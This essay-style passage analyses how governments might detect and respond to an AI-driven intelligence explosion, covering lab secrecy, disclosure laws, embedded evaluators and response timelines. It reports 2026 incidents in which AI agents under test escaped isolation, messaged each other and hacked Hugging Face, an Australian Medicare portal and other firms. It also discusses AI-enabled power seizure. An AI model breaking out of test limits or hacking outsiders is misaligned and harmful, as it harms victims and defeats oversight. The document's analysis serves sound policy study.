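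Secrecy towards staff matters because employees are a likely source of leaks. If AI systems take over the work of 990 people on a thousand-person project, only ten people remain who might leak information about it.

### An explosion without new chips

Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, argue that an intelligence explosion inside a company might give outsiders no warning. Until now, outsiders have been able to watch for large purchases of chips and other resources. An explosion that comes from better software needs no such purchases, so a company could go from ordinary models to extremely capable ones on machines it already owned. Customers and researchers also cannot test a model until the company releases it.

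To show how fast this could be, Stix and colleagues imagine an AI system that triples a company's rate of progress in algorithmic efficiency, from a threefold gain each year to a ninefold one. A ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row, so the company makes what was previously a year's progress in six months. "Triples" is therefore misleading, because the progress multiplier is two. With a multiplier of three, efficiency would grow 27-fold in a year, and the same progress would take four months.

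Laboratories keep building data centres and would do so with or without an intelligence explosion, so an outsider who sees a new one learns little about what is happening inside the laboratory. Tracking chips would therefore be a poor way for a government to detect an explosion.

Outsiders would probably still get some warning. A laboratory that moved most of its chips from serving customers to research would have to ration its products or raise its prices, and customers would notice within days. A popular new product can cause the same shortage, but the shortage would still be a good enough reason for a regulator to ask questions. Some laboratories have also begun to publish figures on automated research since Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025. Publication is voluntary, though, so a company could stop releasing the figures once they became alarming.

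Secrecy can also bring the point of no return closer. Stix and colleagues describe how a small group with sole access to a very capable system might use it to manipulate the public, or to break into automated military systems and seize power. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom could expose it, but this kind might need only a few. If people could otherwise have acted until month 17 of an explosion, but such a group took control in month 14, the window would close three months early, in addition to the time already lost to late detection.

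### The cost of the same delay, early and late

If secrecy delays detection by three months, the response window shrinks by three months whenever the delay occurs, but outsiders miss far more progress if it comes late in an explosion than early. In the 17-month timeline, where each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before, software improves about 1.6-fold in the first three months and about 14-fold in the last three. At the pace of the first doubling, a 14-fold improvement would have taken 17 months.

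The table compares this with delays of 42 days, as with Mythos Preview, and six months, which is how long OpenAI had GPT-4 internally before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues. The last column uses the earlier estimate that a public capability index would first show the acceleration in month 13, and assumes that the point of no return is month 17.

| Delay before outsiders see results | Growth hidden at the start | Growth hidden just before the ninth doubling | Window for an observer of public scores |
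|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 4 months |
| 42 days | 1.2-fold | 4.7-fold | 2.6 months |
| 3 months | 1.6-fold | 14-fold | 1 month |
| 6 months | 2.6-fold | 50-fold | None |

A government that needs two months to act could still respond in time if a company announced a model 42 days late, but not if the delay were three months. Regulators could misjudge this risk from their experience in calmer years. If companies had always announced their models three months late without harm, regulators would have little reason to object until an intelligence explosion was under way and the delay used up most of their window.

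The table assumes that companies eventually release their best models. If they sell only weaker versions, the public index will always understate their progress, and an observer who relies on it may never see the full acceleration.

### What AI researchers expect companies to do

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and non-profits.

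Of the 20 out of 25 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on other circumstances. The paper's summary says that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. That is a looser prediction, because a company could do so and still release some models.

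Half of 20 people is weak evidence about what researchers in general believe. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent, and this sample was not random. Field and colleagues recruited ten participants through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations, which probably favoured people who already took the subject seriously. They also had Claude classify the participants' positions from the transcripts, so some may be misclassified.

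In 12 interviews, participants said a company might keep a research-capable model internal because releasing it would help competitors catch up. In 10, they mentioned the limited supply of computing power, since a chip that serves a customer cannot run an experiment at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. If that is right, a company would need very large profit margins to justify selling its computing power to customers instead of using it for research.

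Several participants said companies need not choose between releasing a model and keeping it. One expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and use it to train cheaper ones for sale, a technique known as distillation. Keeping the original would also stop rivals from distilling it themselves. Anthropic later did something similar for a different reason, releasing one new model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is available to a few trusted partners without the relevant safeguards. This hides less than distillation would, because outsiders can still measure how good Fable 5 is at programming or mathematics, which is most of what they need to estimate the pace of progress.

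### Sales, leaks and boasts

The main pressure against secrecy is financial. In ten of the interviews, people argued that companies have to release good models to earn revenue and satisfy investors. The founder of a start-up said that laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and that holding a model back is expensive. A researcher at a leading company said that laboratories know little about most industries, so they gain more by selling AI to people who do.

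This pressure works slowly. A company that raises money once a year can hide a model for two months without disappointing anyone. In the last two months of the 17-month timeline, its software would improve more than sevenfold. The pressure may also weaken as an explosion proceeds, because the research AI can do becomes more valuable relative to what customers will pay. Investors might even prefer secrecy if they learned privately what the company had.

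Leaks can also be slow. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. The article appeared in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the disclosure came too late to warn anybody. Spies and departing employees may inform a rival much sooner, but that doesn't help a government unless the rival tells it.

Field and colleagues' participants also mentioned a culture of boasting. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Outsiders learn something from such claims, but companies make them to sell products, so a careful regulator would discount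 them. Brockman also made his claim on the day of release, after OpenAI's staff had been using the model for weeks. An executive who wanted to hide an explosion could say nothing, and outsiders could not tell his company from one with nothing to report.

### Reasons for keeping secrets

Some secrecy makes people safer. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* describes it as the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a company initially withheld from the public altogether, and argues that a public release would have let anyone with a credit card attack almost any software. That argument justifies withholding the model, but not concealing its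 existence or its scores, both of which Anthropic published.

The risk of theft gives laboratories a reason to hide their methods. If a laboratory published a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, every rival and hostile government could use it within months. But a regulator trying to detect an acceleration mainly needs to know how much efficiency improved and whether AI was responsible. The laboratory could show the regulator the size of the gain and let a few trusted reviewers examine the method.

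The argument that secrecy reduces racing is harder to assess. Stix and colleagues suggest that a company might stop releasing its best models, or information about them, partly to slow the race with its competitors. A rival that learns of a tenfold acceleration elsewhere may well drop its safety tests to catch up. The danger could be greater between states, since Chan and colleagues warn that a state might threaten or take pre-emptive action if it expected a rival to gain a decisive military lead. But a rival that knows nothing may assume the worst and race anyway. Secrecy works best against racing when nobody suspects there is anything to hide, which becomes less likely once every laboratory is openly trying to automate its research.

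Accuracy is also a reason for a short delay. In the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use, Anthropic's staff credited it with several major research contributions, but the claims did not hold up under closer examination. If the company had immediately reported each claim to a government, officials would have received a series of false alarms. A few weeks of checking seems reasonable when software takes months to double in quality, but it is much harder to justify when the next doubling takes two weeks. At that stage, the laboratory would do better to report the claim together with its doubts.

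### How long companies have held models back

The dates that companies have published for 2026 give only a rough idea of the usual delay.

| Model | Inside the company | First public information | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | In use from 24 February | System card of 7 April | Selected partners only |
| GPT-6 Astra | In use by 7 August | 7 August or earlier | 3 September |
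| OpenAI's mathematics model | In use by September | September | None by 6 October |
| Oldest unreleased model in METR's report on Anthropic | Training ended in July | 5 November or earlier | None by 5 November |

Mythos Preview is the only one of these models with an exact date for the start of internal use. OpenAI wrote that it had rolled out Astra internally "weeks before launch". Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that the company had paused internal work with the model that did not meet its stricter controls. Astra was therefore in use inside OpenAI at least 27 days before its release, though the public already knew about it by then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted use before most staff got access, so "first internal use" could refer to more than one date.

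OpenAI published work by its mathematics model without releasing the model. The company announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and on 6 October published 722 of the model's manuscripts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians could check the proofs without having the model. But proofs are poor evidence of how well a model does AI research, and publishing them does not reveal when the model began to work or how much computing power it used.

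Delays before release varied more for models from before 2026. Besides GPT-4's six months, Stix and colleagues cite OpenAI's Voice Engine, a voice-imitation system that the company finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024. All these examples are biased towards short delays, because the table cannot include models that companies never mention. If every system card gave the date of first internal use, as the one for Mythos Preview does, outsiders could at least see whether delays were growing, and rivals would learn nothing of technical value.

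### What the law requires companies to disclose

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the law treats AI systems that companies use only internally. It covers three sets of rules that governments had adopted by January 2026: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models. The New York law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

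| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information about internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments each quarter | The same | General description of the company's safety procedures |
| Detailed report on a model | When the company gives outsiders access | The same | When the company places it on the market |
| Who judges whether a model has changed enough to report | The company | The company | The company |
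| Register of companies | No | Yes, with renewal every two years | Kwon and Casper mention none |

Both state laws require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. A company must also review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" internally, but neither law defines "extensively". A company might reasonably think that 50 engineers testing a model is not extensive use, and still think so a month later when the model runs thousands of experiments a night, because its use grew gradually.

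Companies also have to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But faster research doesn't count as an incident, so a company whose research went five times faster for half a year without an accident would not have to report it.

The quarterly summaries come closest to giving a government regular warning, but they can be nearly three months out of date. If companies file them on the last day of each quarter, a model that starts work on 1 April first appears in the summary filed on 30 June. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day. By March its abilities may be very different, though the company could call each change too small to disclose. The summaries also omit the underlying test results, and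 neither state law provides an independent way to check what companies report.

European law is harder to interpret. Kwon and Casper argue that the AI Act probably covers most models that do real work inside a company. One of its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system to use. Yet they conclude that regulators would mainly receive the general description of safety procedures for purely internal systems, because the code requires a detailed report only when a company places a model on the market. If the recital applies to internal systems as they suggest, it could trigger the detailed report too. They note that key boundaries remain untested, so a company that wanted to delay would have room to argue.

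California's law also protects employees who report concerns, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The first person to notice that training runs are improving unusually fast may be a researcher without that responsibility. According to Kwon and Casper, New York's law has no equivalent protection.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed federal law, would let officials demand a company's code, training data and model. These powers would not be enough by themselves, because officials would have to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a highly capable system internally for years without anyone enforcing the rules.

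Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that existing reporting rules either cover automated AI research poorly or do not specify what companies must measure. The second fault seems worse for detecting an explosion. A company could follow every rule on catastrophic risk and still leave out of its quarterly summary how fast its algorithms were improving. Adding the pace of progress and the share of research done by AI would make the summary evidence of an acceleration, and monthly filing would cut the longest delay to about a month.

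Almost all of Field and colleagues' participants favoured some form of such transparency, but they were divided over fixed "red lines" that would trigger a strong response. One participant objected that the more exactly a red line defines a danger, the less well the definition matches the danger itself. The same objection applies to reporting thresholds. If a company had to report only when its model passed a certain test, it could speed up its research with a model that did not pass.

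### Evaluators inside the company

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider placing independent evaluators inside some AI companies to audit or supervise their research. They compare this to how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks. An on-site evaluator could see a model on its first day of internal use, examine the original data instead of a summary, and notice a gradual change that would not trigger any reporting rule.

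In the hypothetical 2031 scenario, the government's rule came two months too late because the laboratory kept its evidence to itself for three months. If an evaluator had seen that evidence in April and had the right to inform the government within two weeks, the rule would have taken effect about two weeks before the last day it could have been useful. Without that right, the evaluator's access to the evidence would not have made the rule take effect any sooner.

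METR published its report on Anthropic 12 weeks after it began investigating. If evaluators share their findings only in a final report, a government may wait almost as long as it would for a quarterly summary. Redactions also limited what other people could check, although METR did publish its overall estimate of the speed-up. A company can protect its methods and still let evaluators publish an overall estimate every month.

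Chan and colleagues also propose that outsiders evaluate a system before the company starts to use it internally, which would remove the concealment period for the evaluators. Companies have already accepted a delay at this stage. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before giving staff wide access, and OpenAI introduced tests that Astra models must pass before internal use. Both companies ran these checks themselves, so the checks protected against a dangerous model but did not inform anyone outside the company.

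Embedded evaluators have drawbacks. Each additional person with access increases the risk of theft, and evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to report bad news. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse their powers over AI research, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. Bank and nuclear regulators face some of the same problems and reduce them by paying their own inspectors and giving them a legal right of entry, which METR did not have at Anthropic.

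Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded outside evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). On 29 September, both companies and four others signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

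There is better evidence of progress at Anthropic than at OpenAI. METR's investigation at Anthropic gave outsiders unusually deep access, but it began a month before Amodei's pledge and ended on 29 October, so it shows that such access is possible but not that it will last. Also before the pledge, OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood Research to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but that investigation concerned one incident rather than the pace of research. To carry out the pledges in full, both companies would need evaluators who stay from one model to the next and can report an acceleration without asking permission.

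## How long responses take

Even if an evaluator inside a laboratory reports an acceleration on the day the evidence appears, the government still has to check the report, choose a measure and carry it out. The process has five stages: noticing a change, attributing it to a cause, telling people with the power to act, deciding on a measure, and acting. Noticing and attributing make up the detection lag for whoever has the evidence first, and any delay in telling others lengthens the lag for them. Deciding and acting make up the response time.

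Nobody has yet had to respond to an intelligence explosion, so there are no direct measurements of these stages. The most useful recent evidence comes from security incidents in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing or using them. None of these incidents involved faster AI research, but three leading AI companies and one government went through similar stages, and most of the dates are public.

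### Four incidents and their dates

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems, and the next day it connected this activity to the break-in. Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role in a statement on 21 July.

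The Australian case took much longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but the other accounts put it in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages released by the government, puts it between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The delay from breach to email was 83 days in either time zone. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day because it uses the Californian date of the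 breach and the Australian date of the email.

Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the earliest break-in to April. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day, sent notices on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

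Google's Gemini also hacked three companies in May, during tests run by Irregular, an Israeli firm that had also worked on Anthropic's tests. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google informed the three companies but saw no need to tell the public, because the model had done no damage. It confirmed the breaches only after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* gives the day as Friday, which makes the date 18 September.

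| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests | Google's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 19 June | From April | May |
| Developer notices | 19 July | By 12 August | 23–24 July | Late July |
| Developer attributes it to its own models | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July | Late July |
| Developer tells those affected | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July | No date published |
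| Public learns of the developer's role | 21 July | 24 September | 30 July | 18 September |
| Measures taken | By 16 July: Hugging Face stops the intrusion; 19 July: OpenAI starts to stop the tests | 15 September: the agency closes the portal | 23 July: Anthropic halts all hacking tests | No date published |
| From breach to public knowledge | 10 days | 97 days | 3 to 4 months | About 4 months |

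The first three columns are based mainly on the developers' own reports and, for Medicare, on government papers. Google's dates come from press reports that quote Google and Irregular.

### Noticing without understanding

OpenAI was slower to respond in the Hugging Face case than the table suggests. In late May, almost eight weeks before the alert of 19 July, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission and post messages to one another. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident, repaired the damage it knew about and let the tests resume. Those leading the response did not know how much the agents were communicating. Within a week, the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI has admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted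 sooner to prevent AI hack*).

An acceleration could go unrecognised in the same way. One team might see its experiments finish in a third of the usual time while managers still plan for a normal year. So a laboratory should count as having detected an acceleration only when someone with the authority to act has the evidence and understands it. By that standard, the Hugging Face detection lag ended on 20 July, though employees had noticed part of the problem in May.

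Outsiders mostly did no better at noticing the breaches. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, but the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing, and neither had the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

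Much of the delay occurred because nobody was looking. Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI's statement of 21 July. It checked 141,006 test runs and in about a day found breaches that had gone unnoticed, in some cases for three months or more. Irregular's warning to Google also followed the Hugging Face news, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach when it reviewed its own past runs. One company's disclosure shortened the detection lag at two others. Similarly, a laboratory that published evidence of an acceleration could prompt its rivals to examine their own figures. They would probably need more than a day to get an answer, because a search through old records can find a break-in, but the evidence for a change of pace may still have to accumulate.

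### Telling, deciding and acting

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded. It has since published rules for disclosing such incidents. Information Age reports that OpenAI promises a public report within six working days for incidents that are ready for disclosure, and within 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Incidents that affect another organisation go on a slower track, and OpenAI says only that it will publish a first notice as soon as possible. A public report could help attackers exploit a flaw that nobody has repaired, which is a good reason to delay the report but not to delay a private warning to the affected organisation.

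The warning was then delayed further inside the government because OpenAI had sent it to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

| Date in September | Event | Time since the email |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI's email arrives | – |
| 11, 2.12 p.m. | Staff read it | 36 hours |
| 14 | After a weekend, they begin to check the claim | 4 days |
| 15, 6 p.m. | They confirm the flaw and close the portal | 5½ days |
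| 19 | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute hear of it | 9 days |
| 22 | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 12 days |
| 24 | The government tells the public | 14 days |

According to KBIA, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September. That was 41 days after OpenAI recorded the breach.

Deciding was the quickest stage for the agency, which closed the portal on the day it confirmed the flaw. Anthropic also halted its hacking tests on the day it began its search. Neither decision caused much disruption, because researchers could do without a statistics website for a while and a company can postpone a test.

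A pause in training costs far more. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, 29 days after it had traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents. If the two weeks were already over by then, the pause began by 4 August, at most 15 days after OpenAI traced the breach. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI moved staff to security and safety work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company's later post *Path to Astra* dates the restart to 28 August.

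A second pause followed within six weeks of the first announcement, by which time OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). The Press Trust of India traced this pause to an incident on 20 September and reported it by 25 September, which would make the delay five days at most. The Associated Press instead connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, in which case OpenAI took much longer. One disputed case cannot establish that OpenAI had become faster, although the shorter delay would be consistent with the company having just made the same decision.

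### How far the comparison with an explosion holds

Some of these stages would probably take longer in an intelligence explosion. Investigators can trace a break-in through records of which system did what, but they would have no such record of how much AI contributed to a laboratory's faster progress. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate this, and its estimate had a wide range. Deciding how to respond would also be harder, because a laboratory that stopped automating its research would give up its main advantage over its rivals.

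Other stages might be shorter. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to the tests in which its agents got loose. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. In an acceleration, hundreds of researchers would also experience the change in their daily work. Australian officials rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact, and they might well have worked through the weekend if the warning had sounded more serious.

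The cases are not a fair sample either, since they include only breaches that someone found and made public. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of them with no known harm. The average of the four delays is therefore a poor guide to how long responses usually take. The cases do show that well-funded organisations can keep a known breach from its victim for a month, leave an urgent email waiting to be opened, or fail to pass a warning beyond one team.

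### How long laws take

A company can stop a test within a day because it already has the power to, but a government may first have to create that power. In Illinois, the governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audits it requires of AI developers start in 2028, at least 17 months later.

The European Union took longer. Its member states gave final approval to the AI Act in May 2024. The Act's duties for companies that make general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, a little over 26 months after the Act's approval. Neither figure includes the time legislators spent writing the law. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce these rules.

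Australia is at an earlier stage. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes a taskforce that the government set up in September to examine whether its procedures suit incidents involving AI. On 23 November, five months after the breach, the government released the papers that show its internal delays. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, so any law would come more than six months after the breach.

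Legislators could shorten these periods. They chose the starting dates partly to let companies prepare and regulators hire staff, and in an emergency they could make a law take effect at once. But passing a law does not create qualified auditors, and a law that requires audits achieves little without them.

### The delays on the 17-month timeline

In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, nine doublings of software quality, each faster than the last, take 17 months. An observer who relies on a public capability index would first see the acceleration around month 13. If the point of no return is month 17, that observer would have a window of four months, and an observer with evidence in month 3 would have 14 months. The table shows which of the delays above would fit into each window.

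| Step | Time it took | Fits into 4 months? | Fits into 14 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic starts a search and halts its tests | Less than a day | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI traces a breach and announces a pause in training | 29 days | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI records a breach and Australia understands it | 41 days | Yes, with about 2½ months left to decide and act | Yes |
| Illinois signs a law and audits begin | At least 17 months | No | No |
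| The EU adopts a law and can enforce it | 26 months | No | No |

Laws on these schedules would come too late even if legislators passed them on the day the acceleration began. The first Illinois audits would start around the ninth doubling, and the EU's powers would take effect about nine months later.

The quicker steps are less reassuring than the table suggests, because they have to happen one after another. If a government took OpenAI's 83 days to hear of the evidence and officials took another 12 to understand it, more than three of the four months would be gone before anyone discussed a measure. Software would keep improving in the meantime, about twelvefold during the last 83 days before the ninth doubling.

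The long delays matter only for powers that do not yet exist. The Commission's 26-month wait was over by August 2026, so its response time to an explosion that starts in 2027 would depend on how quickly it could use the AI Act, assuming the Act covers models that a company keeps to itself. The Illinois audits are a mixed case, because if an explosion began in January 2027, they could start in month 12 at the earliest, when software would be 13 times as good as at the beginning.

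### Plans and limits agreed beforehand

The most direct way to shorten a response is to decide what to do before the evidence arrives. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments keep emergency plans for crises such as mass unemployment, conflict between states and loss of control over AI, and that they rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games. They also suggest that AI companies and data centre operators agree on procedures for incidents, such as a way to pause particular AI research jobs. With that option, an official could stop automated research without cutting off the hospitals and banks that use the same data centre.

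OpenAI adopted a small version of this idea after the Hugging Face breach. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. In early July, by contrast, OpenAI responded to doubt with a repair and a restart. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut the activity down automatically.

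The usual objection to such rules is that they will stop useful work needlessly. How serious this is depends on how much work each alarm stops. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 severe alerts a year, staff fail to clear ten of them within half an hour, and each of those ten leads to a one-day pause. If each pause affects a tenth of the laboratory's computing power, the laboratory loses the equivalent of one full day of computing a year. If each pause affects all of it, the laboratory loses ten days. A government that halted a whole industry would stop far more work each time, so it could not reasonably use such a sensitive trigger.

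A harder problem is making sure the right event triggers the plan. On 5 July, OpenAI used its incident process to deal with an outage, because that was the problem the responders knew about. An emergency plan for an intelligence explosion could fail in the same way if, for example, it were triggered only by a jump in benchmark scores and the first sign was an odd pattern in the laboratory's chip use. Rehearsals can expose some of these gaps, but not those that none of the planners has imagined.

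Limits that a company sets for itself are also weak because the company can change them. A laboratory might promise that its models will improve no more than threefold in any six months, then break the promise when it reaches the limit and a rival is about to overtake it. A legal limit is harder to abandon, but legislators have to choose what to measure and where to set the limit long before they know which measures and thresholds matter.

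### Institutions that use AI

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments use AI in their own work to respond faster. They cite research in which AI helped people find common ground in democratic deliberation. They argue that if AI speeds up both the danger and the response, governments may be able to keep up.

The Medicare case allows a rough estimate of how much time this would save. If a program had read OpenAI's email on arrival and the agency had confirmed the flaw by the following evening, the portal would have closed on 11 September instead of 15 September. That would have cut less than 5 per cent from the 88 days between the breach and the closure. Faster reading by the government does not shorten the wait for a company to send its report, and OpenAI would have saved 29 days by sending its email on 12 August.

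AI would help more in the earlier stages, which require searching enormous records. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which no group of people could have read. Searching continuously could cut detection time from weeks to minutes, as OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to do.

Decisions, however, often take time for reasons other than a lack of analysis. Ministers have to agree with one another, and citizens may want a say. An AI adviser could draft an emergency order quickly, but that wouldn't make a coalition more willing to sign it. Trust may also be a problem, because a government worried about losing control of advanced AI would be relying on advanced AI for advice, perhaps supplied by the company it was considering restricting. Chan and colleagues also warn that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation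 someone would need to seize power. Their remedies include AI tools that help one branch of government check another and a requirement that the government's AI systems obey the law. Such safeguards can take years to establish, so a government that wants to act both quickly and safely has to start on them well before it needs to act quickly.

### Slowing development itself

The remaining option is to postpone the point of no return without changing response time. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Hindustan Times reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Amodei has spoken of gaining an extra year or two.

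An extra year or two would matter a great deal on the 17-month timeline. Suppose a government detects the acceleration in month 3 and adopts a law that, like the EU's, takes 26 months to become enforceable. Without a slowdown, the law takes effect in month 29, a year after the point of no return. A one-year slowdown moves that point to month 29, so the law takes effect at the last moment. A two-year slowdown leaves 12 months to use it.

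A laboratory that slows down alone gains much less, because it can delay the frontier by no more than its own lead. If it leads its closest rival by three months and pauses for a year, the rival catches up after three months and the frontier starts to move again. OpenAI's two-week pause was short enough to fall within a lead of that size, but it would not have given anyone more time to respond if another laboratory had been equally advanced. Even an agreement among all the companies that keep their models closed might not hold the frontier for long. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months, although the developers of open models might also slow down if they had no stronger models to learn from.

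This is why governments' positions matter so much. Donald Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. Under that policy, American laboratories can slow down only voluntarily, and each has to trust competitors at home and abroad to do the same. Even someone who accepts the danger can argue against an American slowdown on the grounds that, if other countries carry on, it gives up the lead and gains little time. That argument is no longer persuasive if the other countries would also agree to slow down and everyone could check that they had.

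Slowing down also has drawbacks. If advanced AI would speed up the discovery of medical treatments, a one-year delay would make some patients wait a year longer for them. Chip factories would keep producing chips during the delay, so laboratories might resume with far more computing power and make up part of it. People can also waste the time they gain. OpenAI used its summer pause to strengthen its security, yet by late September it was pausing again. In the earlier example of a 20-year explosion that everyone sees but nobody agrees how to handle, two more years would still leave the countries four years short of an agreement.

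Patients lose out when AI development slows, which is a reason to slow it only when the extra time has a definite use, such as finishing a half-built audit system. Checking that others have slowed down also takes preparation, and Chan and colleagues want governments to develop tools for verifying agreements about the pace of AI before any such agreements exist. If a government starts building those tools only when it detects an acceleration, building them will use up part of the time that the slowdown is supposed to add.
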